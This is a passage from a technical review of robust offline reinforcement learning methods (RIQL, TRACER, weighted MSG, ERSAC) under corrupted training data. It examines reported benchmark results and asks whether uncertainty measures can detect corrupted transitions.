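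Yang, Wang and colleagues also tested IQL, RIQL and TRACER on a lane-following task in CARLA, a driving simulator. They corrupted all four elements at random, again at a rate of 0.3 and a scale of 1. TRACER did best on average over four seeds. They plotted the scores but did not tabulate them.

### Changing the corruption rate

Yang, Wang and colleagues varied the rate of random simultaneous corruption on Hopper's medium-replay dataset to see how the lead depends on the amount of corruption.

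| Corruption rate | Transitions with at least one false element | RIQL | TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34% | 43.9 ± 10.3 | 79.6 ± 3.5 |
| 0.2 | 59% | 55.9 ± 5.7 | 64.0 ± 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 76% | 22.5 ± 10.0 | 28.8 ± 7.1 |
| 0.4 | 87% | 21.6 ± 6.2 | 25.9 ± 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 15.6 ± 1.8 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |

TRACER led by nearly 36 points at a corruption rate of 0.1 and by 4 to 8 points at the other four rates. RIQL's score at 0.1 is suspicious because it was 12 points lower than at 0.2, although less corruption should make the task easier. An unlucky set of seeds or poorly chosen settings could explain this.

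Both methods' scores fall by more than half as corruption rises from 0.2 to 0.3. TRACER's prediction networks rely on the other elements of a record being correct, so heavy corruption should make them less accurate. Yang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that performance declines with more corruption, and suggest that future methods could draw prior knowledge about clean data from large language models.

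### Ablations and the Huber threshold

In one of two ablations of TRACER's new components, Yang, Wang and colleagues removed the Bayesian part. The resulting version, DRIQL, is RIQL with return distributions in place of single values. On Walker2d with random simultaneous corruption, TRACER did better than DRIQL over four seeds, so learning distributions can't account for all of TRACER's performance in this test. The comparison covers only one dataset, though, and uses a Huber threshold of 1.0, whereas the main experiment on the same data used 0.1. It also doesn't separate the effect of the prediction networks from that of the consistency loss.

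The other ablation keeps these losses but removes the entropy weights. Yang, Wang and colleagues report that TRACER performed better with the weights under simultaneous corruption. If the weights differ as little as the published formulas suggest, it isn't obvious why they should help, and examining their actual values during training would be useful.

The Huber threshold ($\kappa$ here, $\delta$ in RIQL) can matter more than either component. Yang, Wang and colleagues tested four values in two Hopper settings, with two seeds each.

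| Threshold $\kappa$ | Random next states | Adversarial rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 52.6 ± 0.9 | 82.2 ± 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 57.5 ± 13.0 | 61.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 45.1 ± 10.5 | 56.7 ± 1.6 |
| 1.0 | 44.0 ± 6.5 | 51.3 ± 2.1 |

With adversarial rewards, changing the threshold from 1.0 to 0.01 raised the score by about 31 points. By comparison, TRACER's average lead over RIQL is less than 2 points when one element is corrupted. After the threshold was tuned, TRACER beat RIQL in seven of the eight Hopper settings, up from five, but a fair comparison would give RIQL the same hyperparameter search.

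Yang, Wang and colleagues say the main single-element results use RIQL's own settings, which would make them a fairer test, but the settings don't match everywhere. For random errors in Hopper's next states, RIQL used the median of its five critics, while TRACER used the 0.25 quantile. TRACER's thresholds also vary by robot and type of corruption, from 0.001 to 1.0 across the main experiments, so a user would need to know what kind of corruption to expect.

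### Cost and later work

TRACER takes about 19.4 seconds per training epoch on Hopper, compared with 9.2 for RIQL, 14.1 for EDAC and 22.8 for CQL. Yang, Wang and colleagues attribute the extra time to sampling 32 returns for each state and action and to training on states, actions and rewards as observations. On their hardware, a full run averaged 40.6 hours for one of the three robots and took 51 hours for the driving task.

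All of TRACER's scores above come from the group that designed it. Some later studies of corrupted data build on RIQL instead, so they offer limited evidence about TRACER. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* starts from IQL and RIQL policies trained on data with 30% corruption, then continues training on new experience with 50% corruption. It compares several ways of doing this, but TRACER isn't among them. The sharpness-aware experiments also used only IQL and RIQL. An independent comparison of TRACER and RIQL would need more seeds, the same tuning for both, and behaviour cloning as a baseline on every dataset.

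## Can disagreement or entropy tell a corrupted transition from a rare or noisy one?

Disagreement and entropy probably can't reliably tell a corrupted transition from a rare or noisy one, because rare or noisy transitions can look just as uncertain. RIQL, TRACER and uncertainty-weighted MSG all rely on corrupted transitions looking more uncertain than uncorrupted ones. Two experiments support this for groups of transitions, but neither shows that a single corrupted transition stands out.

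### The penalty on corrupted and clean data

Yang, Zhong and colleagues split a dataset into its corrupted and clean parts and measured RIQL's penalty, the gap between the critics' mean estimate and their ensemble quantile, on each part. They repeated the comparison for several ensemble sizes and quantile levels. The corrupted part received the heavier penalty, and the penalty grew with more critics or a lower quantile level.

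Repeating the comparison with a different ensemble size or quantile level adds less evidence than it seems to. Under the normal approximation, the penalty is the critics' standard deviation times a number that depends only on those two settings. Changing them therefore changes how strongly RIQL acts on the standard deviation, but not how well the standard deviation separates corrupted records from clean ones. Suppose the average standard deviation is 1 on clean records and 1.5 on corrupted ones. With the minimum of two critics, the penalties are 0.59 and 0.89. With the minimum of five, they are 1.18 and 1.77. The gap doubles, but the ratio is still 1.5, and ranking the records by penalty would give the same order.

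The comparison also treats each part of the dataset as a group, so the penalties on individual records could overlap heavily between the parts. Yang, Zhong and colleagues don't name the robot or the kind of corruption when they discuss the comparison, although a false reward and a false next state could affect disagreement very differently.

### Entropy in batches of 32

Yang, Wang and colleagues tested TRACER's entropy measure more directly. They labelled each transition as clean or corrupted, hid the labels from the agent, and checked the measure every 50 epochs over 3,000 epochs of training. Each time, they drew 500 batches of 32 corrupted and 32 clean transitions and counted the batches in which the corrupted transitions had the higher average entropy.

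Under simultaneous corruption, this count oscillated but tended to rise during training. Corrupted data also tended to have higher entropy when TRACER trained without its entropy weights, so the weights don't create the whole difference, though they may enlarge it. Yang, Wang and colleagues suggest that corrupted records can end up with higher entropy because the weights reduce their influence on training. The same process could reduce the influence of a clean record that happens to start with high entropy.

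Yang, Wang and colleagues call the count "measurement accuracy", but it measures accuracy on batches, not single transitions. Averaging 32 values removes most of the variation between records, so a tiny difference becomes easy to see.

Suppose the entropies of clean and corrupted records both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and the corrupted mean is 0.3 higher. The difference between the average of 32 corrupted records and the average of 32 clean ones has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/32} = 0.25$, so the corrupted average is higher with probability $\Phi(0.3/0.25)$, or about 88%. For one corrupted and one clean record, the standard deviation of the difference is $\sqrt{2}$, so the corrupted record has the higher entropy with probability $\Phi(0.3/\sqrt{2})$, or about 58%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

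The next table repeats the calculation for other gaps. Its last column gives the share of corrupted records above a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of clean records.

| Gap in standard deviations | Corrupted batch average is higher | Single corrupted record is higher | Corrupted records caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66% | 53% | 12% |
| 0.3 | 88% | 58% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 64% | 22% |
| 1.0 | Over 99.9% | 76% | 39% |
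| 2.0 | Over 99.9% | 92% | 76% |

A measure could therefore miss most corrupted records and still give them the higher average entropy in all 500 batches. A few extreme records could also raise the corrupted average above the clean one in most batches. If 5% of corrupted records had entropies 20 standard deviations above normal and the other 95% looked like clean ones, the corrupted average would be higher in about 90% of batches.

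A weak signal might still be useful, because weighting doesn't have to classify each record correctly. With a gap of 0.3, weights of $1/\exp(H)$ and 30% of records corrupted, the corrupted share of the total weight falls from 30% to about 24%. But the weights also vary widely among clean records. If those records are equally reliable, this variation makes a weighted average over them only as precise as an unweighted average over 37% as many records.

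### What happens when a method acts on disagreement

If disagreement identified false records well, uncertainty-weighted MSG should improve on MSG most where false records do the most harm. The table shows averages over the three robots under random corruption, from the RIQL and TRACER studies, which both included the weighted version in their comparisons.

| Corrupted element | MSG | Weighted MSG, RIQL study | Weighted MSG, TRACER study |
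|---|---|---|---|
| State | 2.1 | 5.0 | 7.3 |
| Action | 38.3 | 65.7 | 47.0 |
| Reward | 20.3 | 55.6 | 52.8 |
| Next state | 7.2 | 9.6 | 3.1 |

Weighting helped a lot with false rewards in both studies, but barely helped with false states or next states, where MSG does worst. Yang, Zhong and colleagues speculate that the method's explicit uncertainty estimate is unstable. The weights could also have been too mild, so these scores are only indirect evidence about detection.

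### Rare but true

Suppose a dataset contains one record of a robot leaping over a gap for every 20 records of an ordinary stride from the same state. The leap is the better action, and the critics' mean estimate for it is higher by 1. But because the leap has so few examples, the critics' standard deviation is 2 for the leap and 0.2 for the stride. Uncertainty weighting with a threshold $\alpha$ of 0.2 would give each leap a tenth of the weight of a stride in the critics' loss.

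RIQL would discount the leap when it trains the policy. The next table uses five critics and RIQL's usual $\beta$ of 3.

| Quantile level | Leap's lead after the penalty | Policy weight of one leap relative to one stride | Leaps' share of the total policy weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no penalty) | 1.00 | 20 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.35 | 6% |
| 0.1 | −0.64 | 0.15 | 0.7% |

At a level of 0.1, which worked best when all four elements were corrupted, the policy would learn almost nothing from the leaps. That would be right if the leaps were false, but the standard deviation is the same if they are true. The method would need other evidence that the records are true to learn more from them.

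Down-weighting rare transitions does the most harm when rewards are sparse. If few transitions in an antmaze dataset reach the goal, giving them less weight weakens the only signal the agent can use to learn where to go.

### Noisy but true

Suppose a walker crosses both dry ground and ice, and the dataset has thousands of accurate records of each. Its returns are spread evenly between 98 and 102 on dry ground, and between 80 and 120 on ice, where it sometimes slips. The critics have enough data to agree on the average return in both places, so a method based on disagreement would correctly leave the weights unchanged.

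High entropy would make the ice data look suspect. Returns on ice cover a range ten times as wide, so a weight of $1/\exp(H)$ would be a tenth as large, though TRACER's published formulas would make this difference much smaller. TRACER would then give less weight to its prediction and consistency losses on ice, even though every record is accurate. D4RL does little to test for this error.

### False but consistent

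A miscalibrated instrument might add 5 to the reward every time the robot takes a common action in a common state. With 1,000 such records, the critics' value estimates would be similar but too high, and each critic's return distribution would be narrow. Disagreement and entropy would both be low, so a weighting method would treat all 1,000 false records as reliable. The Huber loss wouldn't help either, because the data would have no correct records of that action to make the false ones look like outliers.

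The benchmark experiments corrupt transitions at random, so true records of similar states and actions usually surround the false ones. Corruption from a faulty sensor or a deliberate attack on one part of the dataset could be much harder to detect.

Suppose instead that only 300 of the 1,000 records have a false next state, which raises their return from 100 to 160. TRACER's critic doesn't take the next state as input, so unless it memorizes small differences between records, it will predict the same mixture of 100 and 160 for all 1,000. Entropy rises equally for all of them, so each of the 700 true records loses as much weight as each of the 300 false ones.

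If false rewards cause the higher returns instead, entropy may not rise. The critic can learn to predict 100 when it receives a normal reward and 160 when it receives a false one. Both distributions are then narrow, so the false records keep their full weight.

At a corruption rate of 0.3, about 14% of the corrupted transitions have a false next state and no other error. TRACER's critic receives the same inputs for these transitions as for their clean versions, which limits what TRACER's test can show about false next states.

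### Separating scarcity from noise

Chenreddy and Delage raise the problem that an ensemble can confuse epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose, for example, that each critic estimates an average outcome from its own sample of records. The standard error of its estimate is the standard deviation of the outcomes divided by the square root of the number of records. An action with a standard deviation of 1 and 25 records has a standard error of 0.2, and so does a noisier action with a standard deviation of 10 and 2,500 records. The critics disagree equally about both actions, although the error comes mainly from a lack of data for the first and from noise for the second.

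One version of ERSAC, Chenreddy and Delage's 2026 algorithm, replaces the ensemble with an epinet, a network that also takes a random vector $z$ as input. Changing $z$ changes the value estimate, much like switching to a different critic. To train the epinet, they assign each transition a fixed random unit vector $c$ and add $\bar\sigma\langle c, z\rangle$ to its value target, where $\bar\sigma$ sets the size of the added noise. This noise tends to cancel out when many transitions share a state and action.

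In an idealised case with a separate value for each action, the spread that this noise causes is about $\bar\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ for an action with $n$ records. With $\bar\sigma = 1$, it is 0.2 for the quiet action and 0.02 for the noisy one. The spread now reflects the amount of data rather than the randomness of the outcomes. Real networks share weights between states and start from a random prior, so they won't separate these two effects as cleanly.

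The experiments test whether such estimates lead to better policies. In RiverSwim, a small tabular problem, ERSAC with a 90% ellipsoid scored 60 with 10 transitions per state, while SAC-N scored 47. With 1,000 transitions per state, the scores were 100 and 99. The advantage should shrink in this way as data accumulates if ERSAC measures epistemic uncertainty better.

Returns can't show why the method was uncertain about any given action, though. The epinet version matched CQL and IQL on the Atari games Pong and Breakout. Chenreddy and Delage take this as a sign that its uncertainty shrinks when the data is adequate, but many other properties of an algorithm could produce similar scores.

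Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty more accurately would help distinguish rare transitions from noisy ones, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal corrupted ones. A corrupted transition in a well-covered region has low epistemic uncertainty, and the scatter it adds can look like ordinary randomness. Detecting it requires a further assumption about uncorrupted data, such as that most similar transitions are correct or that a robot's position can't jump between two time steps.

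### A test that could settle the question

A direct test would corrupt known transitions and record the uncertainty of every transition, corrupted or clean. It would then plot, for every possible threshold, the share of corrupted transitions caught against the share of clean ones wrongly flagged. The area under this curve is the probability that a random corrupted transition has higher uncertainty than a random clean one, which is 58% in the example with a gap of 0.3. Yang, Wang and colleagues already compute what this test needs for 16,000 draws of corrupted transitions and 16,000 of clean ones in each check, so they could plot these curves without training new agents.

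A test of whether disagreement or entropy detects corruption should use a dataset with common and rare actions, each with both predictable and random outcomes. Each of these four groups should contain both true and false records. A measure of corruption would have to separate true from false records within every group. If it separated them only in the pooled data, it might be detecting rarity or noise instead. The test should also report results separately for each corrupted element of the transition, and include both corruption that affects one region consistently and corruption scattered at random.

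Simple detectors would provide a useful baseline. Random corruption at scale 1 draws rewards from −30 to 30. If genuine rewards lie between −2 and 8, a range check would catch five out of six corrupted rewards without any critics. Another baseline, where trajectories are unbroken, would be to compare each state with the ones just before and after it, as ADG does.

Finally, the test should check whether detection explains any improvement in the policy. One control would shuffle the weights randomly among the transitions, which keeps their distribution but removes any link to corruption. If the agent did as well with shuffled weights, the benefit must come from something else, such as smaller training updates. Another control would set the weights from the true labels, which would show how much a perfect detector could improve the policy.
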